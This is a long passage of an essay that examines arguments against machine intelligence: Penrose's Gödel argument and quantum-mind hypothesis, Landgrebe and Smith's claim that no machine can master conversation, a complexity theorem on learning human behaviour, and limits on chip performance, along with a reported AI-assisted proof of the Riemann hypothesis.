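In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose added an argument that does not require anyone to inspect F and see that it is sound, meaning that it proves only truths. Penrose (1996) restated it in a reply to his critics, roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that F contains every method of mathematical proof open to human beings. For short, "I am F".
2. Human methods of proof are sound. So if I am F, then F is sound, and so is F′, which is F with the extra assumption "I am F".
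3. It follows that G(F′) is true and that F′ cannot prove it.
4. But I have just worked out that G(F′) is true by assuming that I am F, and this is exactly the kind of reasoning F′ is supposed to contain.
5. That is a contradiction, so I am not F. The same reasoning excludes every other formal system.

Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, thought this argument much better than the earlier versions but faulted its second step, where the reasoner assumes that it is sound. Using an idea from Daryl McCullough, he showed that this assumption alone leads to a contradiction. Suppose a reasoner can do arithmetic, can reflect on its own beliefs and is certain that they are consistent. Gödel's method gives a sentence G that amounts to "I do not believe G". The reasoner can work out that believing G would make its beliefs inconsistent. Since it is certain that they are consistent,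 it concludes that it does not believe G. That conclusion is G itself, so the reasoner now believes G, and its beliefs are inconsistent.

This proof does not require the reasoner to be a computer. Chalmers therefore attributes the contradiction to the reasoner's certainty that it is sound, rather than to the supposition that the mind is a formal system. He concludes that people may well be sound but cannot know it beyond all doubt.

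Penrose replied that a reasoner can consistently trust itself if that trust covers only "P-sentences", which state that a particular Turing machine calculation never stops. He imagines a reasoner that asserts all the true P-sentences and no false ones. For this reasoner, the problematic sentence G is not a P-sentence, so the reasoner never has to judge whether G is true.

The reply works for the reasoner he describes, which is not a computer. But for an actual program, "this program never outputs this sentence" is a P-sentence, so a program that knew its own code and trusted itself in this way would still run into the contradiction. Penrose infers that people, who do trust their methods of proof, are not programs. Someone who thinks people are programs can instead infer that this trust falls short of certain knowledge. Logic alone doesn't decide between the two inferences, but Frege's experience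 makes the second easy to accept.

### Why a quantum computer would not be enough

Unlike Lucas, Penrose was not content to leave the mind unexplained by physics. He regards the brain as a physical object, so in his view, if conscious thought is uncomputable, some physical process in the brain must be uncomputable too.

Penrose could not find a noncomputable process in established physics. He thought Newton's mechanics and Maxwell's electromagnetism were probably computable in every way that matters. Chaotic systems are unpredictable in practice, but a computer can follow their equations in principle. Quantum computers don't provide such a process either, because a classical machine can imitate them slowly, and Penrose noted that they "do not perform noncomputable operations".

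Randomness does not help either. Muraleedharan (2022), in *Turing Machines Cannot Simulate the Human Mind*, argues that a device which repeatedly measures quantum states can produce sequences no Turing machine can. That is almost certainly true of an endless series of truly random bits. But an ordinary Turing machine, given enough time, can answer every yes-or-no question that a coin-tossing machine can reliably answer. Muraleedharan's other main example is the question "Is your memory infinite?", which a Turing machine could not settle by scanning its endless tape. A human mathematician knows the answer only because the tape is infinite by definition, and a programmer could give the machine the same definition.

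Penrose therefore looked to a part of quantum theory that physicists still argue about. A quantum state changes smoothly, following an exact equation, until it is measured, when it seems to jump at random to one of several outcomes. Penrose thinks the jump is a real event that gravity causes, whether or not anyone is observing. A mass in two places at once would bend space and time in two ways at once, and he considers such a combination unstable. In his account, the more the two differ, the sooner the state jumps to one of them. He calls this "objective reduction", and suggests that the outcome follows a law that no computer could calculate, rather than being random.

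Nobody has written down such a law. Penrose's own argument also requires it to go far beyond ordinary computation, because Gödel's reasoning applies to many machines more powerful than a Turing machine. He accepts that the missing physics must go beyond a machine that can tell which Turing machines stop, beyond a machine that can tell which of *those* machines stop, and so on up an infinite hierarchy. So even the accelerating Turing machine, a standard example of hypercomputation, could not do what he thinks mathematicians do. He takes this as a sign of how mysterious understanding is, but it could equally be a sign that something is wrong with the premise. It also fits Chalmers's finding that the contradiction is not specific to computers.

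### Microtubules

In 1990 Penrose wrote that the brain seemed too hot to preserve quantum states for any appreciable time. He and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff later proposed that such states might survive in microtubules, hollow tubes 24 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across that form part of a cell's internal skeleton. Their walls consist of 13 columns of a protein called tubulin, which can change shape. In the Penrose–Hameroff model, called orchestrated objective reduction or Orch OR, many tubulins enter a joint superposition of shapes and compute as a quantum computer would. When the superposition reaches the gravitational limit, it collapses. The resulting shapes then alter the strengths of synapses, perhaps across thousands of neurons at once.

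In the model, a superposition involving a billion tubulins would collapse after about half a second, according to *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules* by Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński. That corresponds to about a thousand neurons if a tenth of their tubulin takes part. Larger groups would collapse sooner. The superposition has to survive disturbance from its surroundings until then, and it somehow has to extend across the synapses between neurons. Penrose called extending it across synapses a fundamental problem for the scheme.

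### How long a quantum state could last in the brain

In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, the physicist Max Tegmark (1999) calculated how quickly decoherence would destroy such states. He began with a neuron that is both firing and not firing. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane, so in the superposition each of these ions is in two places about 10 nanometres apart, one on each side. A passing water molecule or ion has a quantum wavelength of only about 0.03 nanometres at body temperature, short enough that one collision fixes which side an ion is on. With a million ions, the first collision comes extremely soon.

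He found that the superposition would last about 10^-20 seconds. For an electrical disturbance travelling along a microtubule, he got 10^-13 seconds. The brain processes that matter for thought take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second, which is at least ten billion times longer. He therefore concluded that one should treat the brain as a classical system.

Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński replied in 2002. They agreed with Tegmark about the firing neuron, which plays no part in Orch OR, but said he had analysed the wrong microtubule model. He had assumed that the superposed states were at least 24 nanometres apart, the width of the whole tube. Orch OR needs a separation of only about the width of an atomic nucleus, some ten million times smaller. In Tegmark's formula, the survival time is inversely proportional to the separation, so this change alone makes the survival time about ten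 million times longer. They also objected that his formula makes quantum states last longer at higher temperatures, the opposite of what physicists observe.

| Superposed state | Source | Calculated survival time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron firing and not firing | Tegmark | 10^-20 |
| Disturbance along a microtubule | Tegmark | 10^-13 |
| Tubulin shapes | Hagan and colleagues | 10^-5 to 10^-4 |
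| Tubulin shapes, with water ordered by a surrounding gel | Hagan and colleagues | 10^-2 to 10^-1 |

Only the last row overlaps with the brain's timescale, and it assumes that a gel of the protein actin organises the water around microtubules well enough to shield them. Nobody had measured any of the times in the table. Other assumptions give different times. *Quantum Models of Mind*, a 2004 paper, lists 10^-9 and 10^-16 seconds for two ways a microtubule might interact with its surroundings.

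The small separation protects the superposition because the two states affect their surroundings in nearly the same way. But this also creates a difficulty. The states are supposed to have different effects on a synapse, so something in the neuron must eventually respond differently to each.

Tegmark's calculation therefore rules out quantum superpositions of whole firing neurons, an idea his critics don't defend. Orch OR remains possible, but only under very favourable conditions.

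### Experiments with anaesthetics

Anaesthetics reversibly switch off consciousness, and Hameroff has long argued that they do it partly by acting on microtubules. In 2024 Michael Wiest's group at Wellesley College reported a test on rats. They injected some rats with epothilone B, a drug that stabilises microtubules, and then gave them the anaesthetic gas isoflurane. The treated rats took 69 seconds longer on average to lose the reflex that turns them back onto their feet.

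This is evidence that microtubules have something to do with anaesthesia. But a drug that stiffens a cell's skeleton could affect neurons in many ordinary chemical ways, so the result is not evidence of quantum states.

An experiment by Aarat Kalra, Gregory Scholes and colleagues, published in 2023, tested the physics more directly. They excited microtubules with ultraviolet light and found that the energy moved about 6.6 nanometres through the protein, further than standard theory predicted. Two anaesthetics shortened the distance. But 6.6 nanometres is shorter than one tubulin unit (8 nanometres), and the microtubules were in a laboratory preparation, not a brain.

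Neither result is about what the brain computes. If later experiments found long-lived quantum states in microtubules and showed that they influence when neurons fire, the brain might be a quantum computer, and engineers would have some reason to think that a classical imitation could be impractically slow. Penrose's claim would still need evidence that the collapse follows an uncomputable law. He accepts that no experiment could observe this directly. Physicists would have to confirm a theory of the collapse in other ways and then prove mathematically that it is uncomputable. Penrose doesn't have that theory yet.

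### Pearce and the binding problem

David Pearce, the philosopher who joined the 2013 LessWrong discussion, also thinks that consciousness depends on quantum states, but for a different reason. Different groups of neurons respond to an object's colour, shape and movement, yet a person sees one red ball rolling past. The binding problem is how to explain this. Pearce argues that separate classical parts, whether neurons or transistors, could produce only separate specks of experience. In his view, a single perception requires the neurons to be in a joint quantum state.

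Pearce does not see Tegmark's numbers as a problem, because he accepts that such states vanish almost at once and thinks that conscious life is a rapid succession of them. He predicts that experimenters will find organised states lasting less than a trillionth of a second, which is compatible with Tegmark's figure of 10^-13 seconds for microtubules. But his prediction also requires the states to span many neurons, and Tegmark's figure for a single firing neuron is ten million times shorter.

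His view does not rely on Gödel's theorem or uncomputable physics. It has two parts, which call for different evidence. The first, that digital computers have no unified experience, is a claim about consciousness, which no test of performance can settle. The second, that they will therefore never efficiently do complex tasks that depend on binding, is a claim about ability. Classical programs can combine separately stored features without any quantum state. Attention, which lets a language model connect "hates" with "Alice" and "Bob", is one way to do this. So a machine can solve the practical problem of binding, whether or not it experiences anything.

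### A computer and the Riemann hypothesis

Penrose expected computers to fall short in much more than the special case of Gödel sentences. He concentrated on mathematics because the uncomputable element was easiest to make precise there, but he thought it could matter at least as much elsewhere. *Shadows of the Mind* includes a dialogue with a robot mathematician, and Penrose wrote in 1996 that he did not believe a computer-controlled robot could converse as easily or sound as intelligent. Unlike Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, who wrote later, he offered no separate theory of conversation. Feferman also thought machines could not share the understanding by which mathematicians find their proofs. He described this understanding as a combination of heuristic reasoning, insight and inspiration, and said it was ridiculous to imagine mathematicians generating one formal proof after another until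 the right one appears.

The Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, became a test of these expectations in November 2026. It dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function. For numbers s greater than 1, this function is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, and mathematicians extend it to complex numbers. The hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every point where the function equals zero lies on a single vertical line. This limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spaced.

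It also happens to be equivalent to a P-sentence, the type on which Penrose rests his case. The mathematician Jeffrey Lagarias showed that the hypothesis is true exactly if every whole number n satisfies

σ(n) ≤ H + e^H × ln(H),

where σ(n) is the sum of n's divisors and H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. For n = 6, the divisors 1, 2, 3 and 6 add up to 12, and the right-hand side is about 12.8. A program could check one number after another and stop at the first exception. The Riemann hypothesis says that this program never stops.

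On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with the company's AI model, Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026). Alpöge guided the approach, but *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that Lean's community certified it on 21 November, after several independent checks. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a larger family of functions. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that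 outside computer checks confirmed both results, along with a 76,000-line version posted on 25 November.

Checking a proof is mechanical, and neither Lucas nor Penrose ever doubted that computers could do it. But no computer could have found this proof by listing all possible Lean texts in order, because there are far too many. Claude needed some way to pick out promising ideas, which Penrose and Feferman attributed to insight. Claude runs on classical chips, so ordinary computation supplied whatever insight the problem required beyond Alpöge's.

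Alpöge's own account makes it hard to credit him with the decisive ideas, as someone who sides with Penrose might, and other recent results, such as the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, were also AI-generated. Penrose's defender could better reply that Claude borrowed its understanding from the human mathematicians whose writing it learned from. Penrose argued similarly that if a computer merely looks up stored answers, whoever stored them had to understand the questions. Claude certainly learned a great deal from human work, but nobody could have stored this answer, because nobody had found it in 167 years.

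The Gödel argument is unaffected, because proving other theorems, however impressive, cannot refute its claim that each consistent machine has at least one truth it cannot prove. Lean has accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but if Lean is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. Mathematicians who accept the new proof rely on that consistency without being able to prove it in Lean. Boolos said much the same in 1990 about mathematicians' position towards ZF.

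## The claim that no machine can master conversation

Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, have the theory of conversation that Penrose lacked. They are materialists, and they rely on neither Gödel's theorem nor undiscovered physics. They argue that nobody can give a computer a good enough mathematical model of how people talk. Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, put it roughly like this:

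1. No mathematical model can describe the behaviour that occurs in human dialogue.
2. So no computer program can implement such a model.
3. A machine cannot have AGI unless it can emulate human dialogue.
4. So there can be no AGI.

Landgrebe and Smith expanded this argument into a book in 2022. The second edition, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025), has the same core argument. The reviewer in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* looked for the best book-length technical argument against imminent, world-ending AI and chose this book.

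Landgrebe and Smith leave consciousness aside. Searle allowed that a computer might behave just like a person without understanding anything. Landgrebe and Smith deny that a computer could converse like a person at all, so a machine that did would prove them wrong.

Some AGI researchers, including Goertzel, wrote that conversation is enough to show general intelligence but not necessary for it. Landgrebe and Smith reply that an AGI would be of little use without language. A robot that carries goods has to understand a shouted warning, and a program that processes insurance claims has to interpret the documents precisely. They also object to defining intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments, without reference to people. Under that definition, they argue, the roundworm *C. elegans* would count as intelligent because it reproduces in a compost heap.

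This is a good reason to want an AGI that can talk, but it doesn't show that every general intelligence must converse as people do. Even if general intelligence doesn't require this, the claim about conversation matters here because, if true, it means that computers cannot fully master language.

### A robot at a road accident

Landgrebe and Smith imagine an AGI working as a police officer at a traffic accident. Before it speaks, it has to understand what has happened and find words that suit the particular people involved, who may be very upset. Landgrebe and Smith think a stock opening is typically inadequate, such as one in which automated officer Hal announces that it has registered the driver's participation in an accident and asks for a licence.

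The next few exchanges are harder still. Suppose the robot asks the driver whether she is hurt, and she says, "I'm fine, but he came out of nowhere." She may be in shock, so the robot shouldn't just take her word that she is fine. "He" could be another driver or a child on a bicycle, and the robot has to look around to find out. She has also begun explaining the accident without being asked, perhaps because she is afraid of being blamed. If the robot now asks how fast she was driving, she may try to protect herself instead of helping.

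On their account, all conversation is like this. Each speaker brings a lifetime of habits, abilities and memories, and has intentions that can change with every utterance. Much of the meaning is implicit in the setting, the tone of voice or what the speakers assume about each other. What someone says can depend on much earlier parts of the conversation, so a model that uses only the latest state will fail.

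They concluded that machine learning could not help because conversations vary as much as human culture does, so there would never be enough data. In their view, recorded interviews were too stylised, and recordings of people talking to Siri or Alexa were worthless as training data because one speaker is a machine. Recordings also left out whatever the speakers did not make explicit.

They would accept a machine as strong evidence of AGI if it met four conditions:

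- It can hold convincing conversations of any length, and its human partner can pursue their own aims without the special effort that talking to a machine requires.
- It does more than react to prompts, and takes part as a person normally would.
- It speaks aloud.
- It can see the person and respond to their gestures and facial expressions.

This is much more demanding than Turing's five-minute typed conversation, and Landgrebe and Smith say that passing the 1950 version of the test would not be a useful criterion. Some of it is stricter than mastery of conversation requires, since blind people converse perfectly well.

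### Why they think no model is possible

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, trace the problem to what they call complex systems. These evolve, exchange energy with their surroundings, never settle into equilibrium, behave differently in different contexts and have no fixed set of possible states. They say a person in a social environment is such a system, and mathematics can describe it only partially and for limited purposes.

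Their formal argument is about ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They borrow a counterexample from Ole Peters, in which each round multiplies a gambler's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average over all gamblers grows by 5 per cent per round. But a win and a loss multiply wealth by 0.9, so a typical gambler loses about 5 per cent per round. If everyone starts with $100, the expected average after 100 rounds is about $13,000, while someone with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 cents.

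Developers train a model on past examples and usually assume that future cases will come from the same distribution. If the distribution changes, a low error on the old examples does not guarantee a low error on new ones. Landgrebe and Smith think this problem always arises when a model deals with human behaviour.

The gamble shows that non-ergodic processes can be easy to model, since a few lines of code reproduce it exactly. Landgrebe and Smith accept that it is much simpler than a real complex system. So their argument depends on a further claim, that conversation lacks stable patterns for a learner to find. But children could not learn to talk without such patterns, and Landgrebe and Smith mention some themselves, such as turn-taking, which seems to exist in all human cultures.

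A system can also succeed without a guarantee that it will. People have no guarantee that their past experience will prepare them for the next conversation. Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain can respond adequately to new situations without preparation, and that this ability is intelligence. But they also hold that the brain is a material system with finite experience, so they need to explain why a computer could not do the same.

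### What a quantum computer would change

Landgrebe and Smith discuss quantum computers only because their opponents might cite them as a counterargument. The physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985 that a universal machine could perfectly simulate every finite physical system. Classical machines could not meet that standard for quantum systems, so he described a universal quantum computer that could. If Deutsch is right and the brain is a finite physical system, a quantum computer could simulate it.

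Landgrebe and Smith answer that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture, and that a simulation needs the right equations and starting conditions. For a brain, the starting conditions would be the quantum state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles and their surroundings, which nobody could measure. Because their objection is to the missing model, not the speed or type of hardware, they expect a quantum computer to fail as a classical one would.

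Unlike Penrose, they do not say that the brain's behaviour would be uncomputable if someone had a model of it. In 2019 they wrote that such models were out of reach "given our current mathematics". In the University at Buffalo press release *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule* (2022), Smith said that overcoming the barriers would take a mathematical revolution more significant than the invention of calculus. Their claim of impossibility therefore rests partly on a forecast of what mathematicians will achieve.

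They add that even an exact simulation of one brain would not predict an open environment, because it would reproduce only one of the many courses events could take. This is true, but the simulated person could still talk. Real people can talk even though they also experience only one course of events and can't predict their environment exactly.

### Modelling a speaker or joining a conversation

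Predicting exactly what the driver will say at the accident would require knowing a great deal about her brain and her past, and even her husband could not do it. But a competent police officer who has never met her can talk to her, because the officer only has to say something suitable and then adjust to her answer.

Landgrebe and Smith sometimes treat modelling human speakers and conversing well as the same task. They say that a machine with dialogue ability would need the full range of human reactions, including misunderstandings and drunken slurring. A model of human speakers would have to reproduce these mistakes. But their own test mainly requires that the human partner can pursue their aims without special effort, so a good conversation partner should avoid most of them.

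The enormous variety of possible utterances also matters less for a machine that only has to take part in a conversation. If a thousand replies would be suitable, it needs to find only one. It still has to cope with whatever the other person says, so variety remains a problem for understanding.

Conversation's dependence on its own history does not rule out a model either. A program can take everything said so far as its input, and large language models do this up to a limit on how much text they can process at once. Human listeners also have to work out what a speaker leaves implicit without seeing into the speaker's mind. They have the advantage of a body and a life among other people, which a machine trained on text knows about only second-hand. Researchers have to build the systems to find out how much a machine can understand from second-hand knowledge.

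Taking part in a conversation requires some ability to predict people. The robot has to guess that a driver may hear a question about speed as an accusation. But a rough guess is often good enough, and training may enable the robot to make one without anyone writing down a theory of how drivers behave.

Landgrebe and Smith deny that training can enable a machine to master conversation. Their opponents cite theorems showing that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set of inputs. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the networks' capacity is therefore not what limits them, but object that the theorems do not show that training will find the right function, or that conversation is a fixed function at all.

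Their case is therefore largely about what machines can learn. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy sorts sceptical arguments by their conclusion: that human-level language is uncomputable, takes too long to compute, cannot be learned from a feasible amount of data, does not fit in the model, or is not computation at all. He finds that a surprising number are really about learning, even when they seem to be about something stronger. He also finds that even the ones he can state precisely are far from proven, often because cognitive science is not developed enough.

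### Their reply to large language models

In 2019, Landgrebe and Smith expected machines to master dialogue only in "highly restricted contexts". Language models now converse about almost anything, so the expectation was wrong even if the models do not meet all four conditions.

Landgrebe and Smith apply their argument to ChatGPT and similar models in the second edition of the book. In the 2026 paper they call such models partial models of a complex system, good at producing mostly correct syntax. They also say language models are very effective in software engineering if people review the output carefully, but they deny that high benchmark scores show general ability.

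Landgrebe and Smith's main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which top systems scored near 80 per cent. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after finding that models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. Leading models scored only about 23 per cent on a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, when it came out in 2025. They acknowledge that the newer test's tasks were also longer and harder, which explains some of the gap.

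OpenAI also found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of 138 problems it audited. Landgrebe and Smith count this against the models, but OpenAI had chosen problems that a strong model did not solve consistently. Some of the faulty tests also rejected correct answers, which would have lowered the models' scores, though memorised solutions would have raised them.

Landgrebe and Smith also criticise Chatbot Arena, where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. Landgrebe and Smith suspect that such votes measure how persuasive an answer is to typical users, not how well a model does in long conversations with real consequences. This criticism is closer to their original subject, but they do not test any model against their four conditions.

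Landgrebe and Smith admit that bad benchmarks do not prove their claim, since a faulty test cannot show that an ability is missing. But they predict that constantly renewed tests will expose machines, which "will not be able to cope with token sequences" absent from their training data. (A token is a word or piece of a word.) Six weeks after the date on their paper, Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day. Because the proof was new, Claude had to produce long sequences that were not in its training data. The prediction is therefore false as a general statement about machines, though Landgrebe and Smith could still say that conversation, unlike mathematics, has no fixed rules.

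### A theorem about learning to be human

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), presents a related claim as a theorem. They accept that human thought is computation, so a suitable program exists, but they argue that no method can find it from examples of human behaviour in a practical amount of time.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can sample as many pairs of situations and human behaviours as she likes. Her data contain no errors or bias, and she can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented. She has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that satisfies

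Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

Here s is a situation described in n bits, B is the set of possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that people might show in that situation. If 10 out of 1,000 behaviours are human-like, picking at random works 1 per cent of the time, and her program must beat that by a margin ε(n). The margin may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 over a fixed power of n. She needs only a non-negligible chance of success.

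Van Rooij and colleagues say this is intractable, meaning that the time needed grows faster than any fixed power of n. The result depends on standard but unproved assumptions related to P≠NP. The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which supplies random samples of bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to say which. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this is intractable. The rest goes as follows:

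1. Suppose Dr. Ingenia has a fast learning method.
2. Give it the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Test the resulting program on new samples. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program beats chance, a perfect predictor exists. Otherwise, it almost certainly does not.
5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so the fast learning method cannot exist.

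Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", wrong in exponentially many situations. They apply this conclusion to language alone as well as to the whole mind. They say that if a system seems very human-like, nobody has tested it critically enough.

If they are right, quantum computers probably would not help either, because the problem is NP-hard.

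### Which data the theorem covers

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identifies the flaw in step 2. Dr. Ingenia's method was supposed to learn from human behaviour, but the proof assumes that it works on any distribution that a fast program can generate, including the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance. Van Rooij and colleagues themselves say that Perfect-vs-Chance has no special connection to human cognition.

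The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn everything of this kind, which computer scientists already knew in broad terms. For example, a fast program could label its strings with a cryptographic function whose output is designed to look random, and a learner would find no usable pattern. But human behaviour has a lot of structure. Someone playing chess nearly always makes legal moves, and people rarely utter random strings of letters.

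Guerzhoy points out that the same proof would work if "human behaviour" were replaced by "labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a standard image collection. It would then show that no computer can learn to label those photographs, or even to tell dark images from bright ones. Neural networks had learned to label the photographs by 2012.

Van Rooij and colleagues argued that real engineers face a harder task than Dr. Ingenia, because her data are perfect. But they also made her task harder by requiring a method that works on every such distribution. The theorem therefore sets no minimum difficulty for learning from people.

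Existing language models beat chance by a huge margin in ordinary typed conversation, so they meet this low pass mark. A random string of a hundred characters is almost never a sensible reply to a question, while a model's reply very often is. This contradicts the claim that today's systems fail even this standard, but not the theorem, which is about what happens as situations get longer without limit.

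Someone might try to repair the proof by pointing out that people can carry out algorithms with pen and paper, including ones whose output looks random. If people encrypted messages this way with a secret random key, a machine that saw only the encrypted messages could never learn to predict them. Guerzhoy replies that this learning problem would be unnatural and uninteresting, and that data which included people's intermediate steps might be much easier to learn from. A repaired proof would also have to define "human-like" exactly and account for the built-in biases of each learning method, since a method that suits human behaviour might succeed where a blind search would take impractically long. Convolutional networks, for example, have a structure that suits natural images.

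In the 2026 paper, Guerzhoy gives a reason to doubt that producing speakers is intractable for every physical process, without claiming to prove that machines can learn human behaviour. If it were intractable for all of them, either P = NP or talking animals appeared on Earth by an exponentially unlikely accident. Evolution had billions of years and a whole planet, so this does not show that engineers can produce speakers with the computers and data they have. But it is a problem for Landgrebe and Smith, because evolution produced people who can talk without anyone having a mathematical model of conversation.

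## Have classical chips reached their limit?

Landgrebe and Smith would expect a machine to fail at conversation however fast its chips were, but Dettmers's 2020 forecast depends on the chips. He expected them to hit hard physical limits within a couple of years, after improving by about another factor of 100. He allowed a further factor of 10 to 100 for neural networks that spread better over many chips.

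Dettmers's "additional capability" could mean the speed of a single chip, the computation developers can put into one model, or what the finished model can do. His forecast looks much better if he meant the speed of a single chip than if he meant what the finished model can do.

### The record for a single chip

Developers have trained most large language models on Nvidia's chips, though Google uses its own. Nvidia publishes the top speeds of its chips, which depend on precision, the number of bits the chip uses for each number. Halving the bits roughly doubles the speed, because the circuits are smaller and the chip moves less data.

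| Chip | 16-bit FLOP/s | Fastest lower-precision FLOP/s | Memory bandwidth | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 1.25 × 10^14 | none | 0.9 TB/s | 300 W |
| A100 (2020) | 3.1 × 10^14 | none | 1.6 TB/s | 400 W |
| H100 (2022) | 9.9 × 10^14 | 2.0 × 10^15 (8-bit) | 3.4 TB/s | 700 W |
| B200 (2024) | 2.25 × 10^15 | 9.0 × 10^15 (4-bit) | 8 TB/s | 1,000 W |

The A100 was new when Dettmers made his forecast. The B200 is about 7 times as fast at the same precision and reads its memory 5 times as fast, but it draws 2.5 times the power, so it does only about 3 times as much work per watt. Using 4-bit arithmetic on the B200 raises the speedup to 29 times. There is little room to lower precision further, since only 2 bits and 1 bit are left.

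Prices are harder to establish. A chip like the V100 cost roughly $10,000 in 2020, and in 2024 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said chips of the B200's generation would cost $30,000 to $40,000. If a B200 costs $35,000, a dollar buys about five times as much 16-bit speed as it did in 2020. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chips and models, estimates that performance per dollar has improved by about 30 per cent a year over the long run, and performance per watt by about 40 per cent.

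On this reading, the ceiling of 100 has held so far, but the timing was wrong because chips kept improving after 2022. The B200, released two years later, is more than twice as fast as the H100.

### GPT-3 and a run 1,600 times larger

Training compute has grown much faster than chip performance. OpenAI used about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP to train GPT-3. Dettmers's two allowances together would multiply that by 1,000 to 10,000, which would put the ceiling between 3 × 10^26 and 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

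Leading developers have mostly stopped publishing these figures. Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, had one of the largest training runs with a public estimate. Epoch AI estimates that it took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 1,600 times as much as GPT-3, which is already inside the range.

The table below gives a rough breakdown of the growth. xAI has said that its cluster had about 200,000 chips, mostly of the H100's generation, but not how long the run took or how fully it used the chips. The run length in the table is therefore an estimate, based on the assumption that the chips ran at 40 per cent of their top 16-bit speed.

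| | GPT-3 | Grok 4 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10,000 | 200,000 | 20 |
| Top speed per chip (FLOP/s) | 1.25 × 10^14 | 9.9 × 10^14 | 7.9 |
| Share of top speed achieved | 21% | 40% | 1.9 |
| Length of run | 14 days | 73 days | 5.3 |

Buying more chips contributed more than improving them. Lower precision contributes nothing here because the table assumes 16-bit arithmetic for both models. If xAI trained in 8 bits and got the full speedup, lower precision would account for a factor of 2 and the run would have taken about five weeks.

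Developers can now go further. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a LessWrong discussion, expected builders to finish one-gigawatt sites for single AI companies in 2026, such as OpenAI's at Abilene in Texas. If each B200 takes 2.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking, a gigawatt is enough for 400,000 of them. Ninety days of training at 40 per cent of top speed would then come to

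400,000 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 2.8 × 10^27 FLOP.

That is 9,000 times GPT-3, just under the top of the range, and 8-bit arithmetic could double it to 18,000 times. These figures describe only what such a site could do. Still, if "capability" meant training compute, hardware that companies are already installing could reach the ceiling that Dettmers said it was wishful thinking to exceed.

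### What is real in the physical limits

Transistors are still much larger than atoms. In a "3-nanometre" process, despite the name, neighbouring gates (the parts that switch the current) are nearly 50 nanometres apart, about 200 times the distance between silicon atoms. But some insulating layers are already only a few atoms thick and leak current if manufacturers make them any thinner.

Progress has slowed as a result. The A100 has 54 billion transistors on one piece of silicon. The B200 has 208 billion, almost four times as many, but on two pieces, each about the size of the A100's, so transistor density only about doubled. Neither piece could be much larger, because the machines that print chips can expose only about 858 square millimetres at a time.

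Heat became a problem around 2005. Until then, smaller transistors ran at lower voltages, so a chip could hold more of them without getting hotter. Voltages have barely fallen since, and each generation of Nvidia's chips has used more power.

The ultimate limit on heat is much further away. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least

kT ln 2 ≈ 2.9 × 10^-21 joules,

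where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. A B200 spends about 4.4 × 10^-13 joules on each 16-bit operation. Even if every operation erases a thousand bits, the chip uses 150,000 times the minimum. Ordinary silicon can't get close to that minimum, because its wires need charging and its transistors need enough voltage to switch reliably. In 2023 Epoch AI estimated that such chips could become roughly 200 times more efficient than they were then, which is not far from Dettmers's two orders of magnitude.

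Moving data causes more trouble day to day. A B200 can read about 4 × 10^12 16-bit numbers per second from its memory, so it must do about 560 operations per number to avoid sitting idle. The A100 needed only 400 per number. Training can meet this requirement because multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ operations on 2n² numbers, or n per number, and n is often in the thousands.

When a chip answers only one user, it reads every weight it needs for each token and uses each weight for one multiplication and one addition, so it spends nearly all its time waiting for memory. The usual remedy is to answer a few hundred users together, so that the chip reads each weight once for all of them.

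### Why a data centre has more room than a chip

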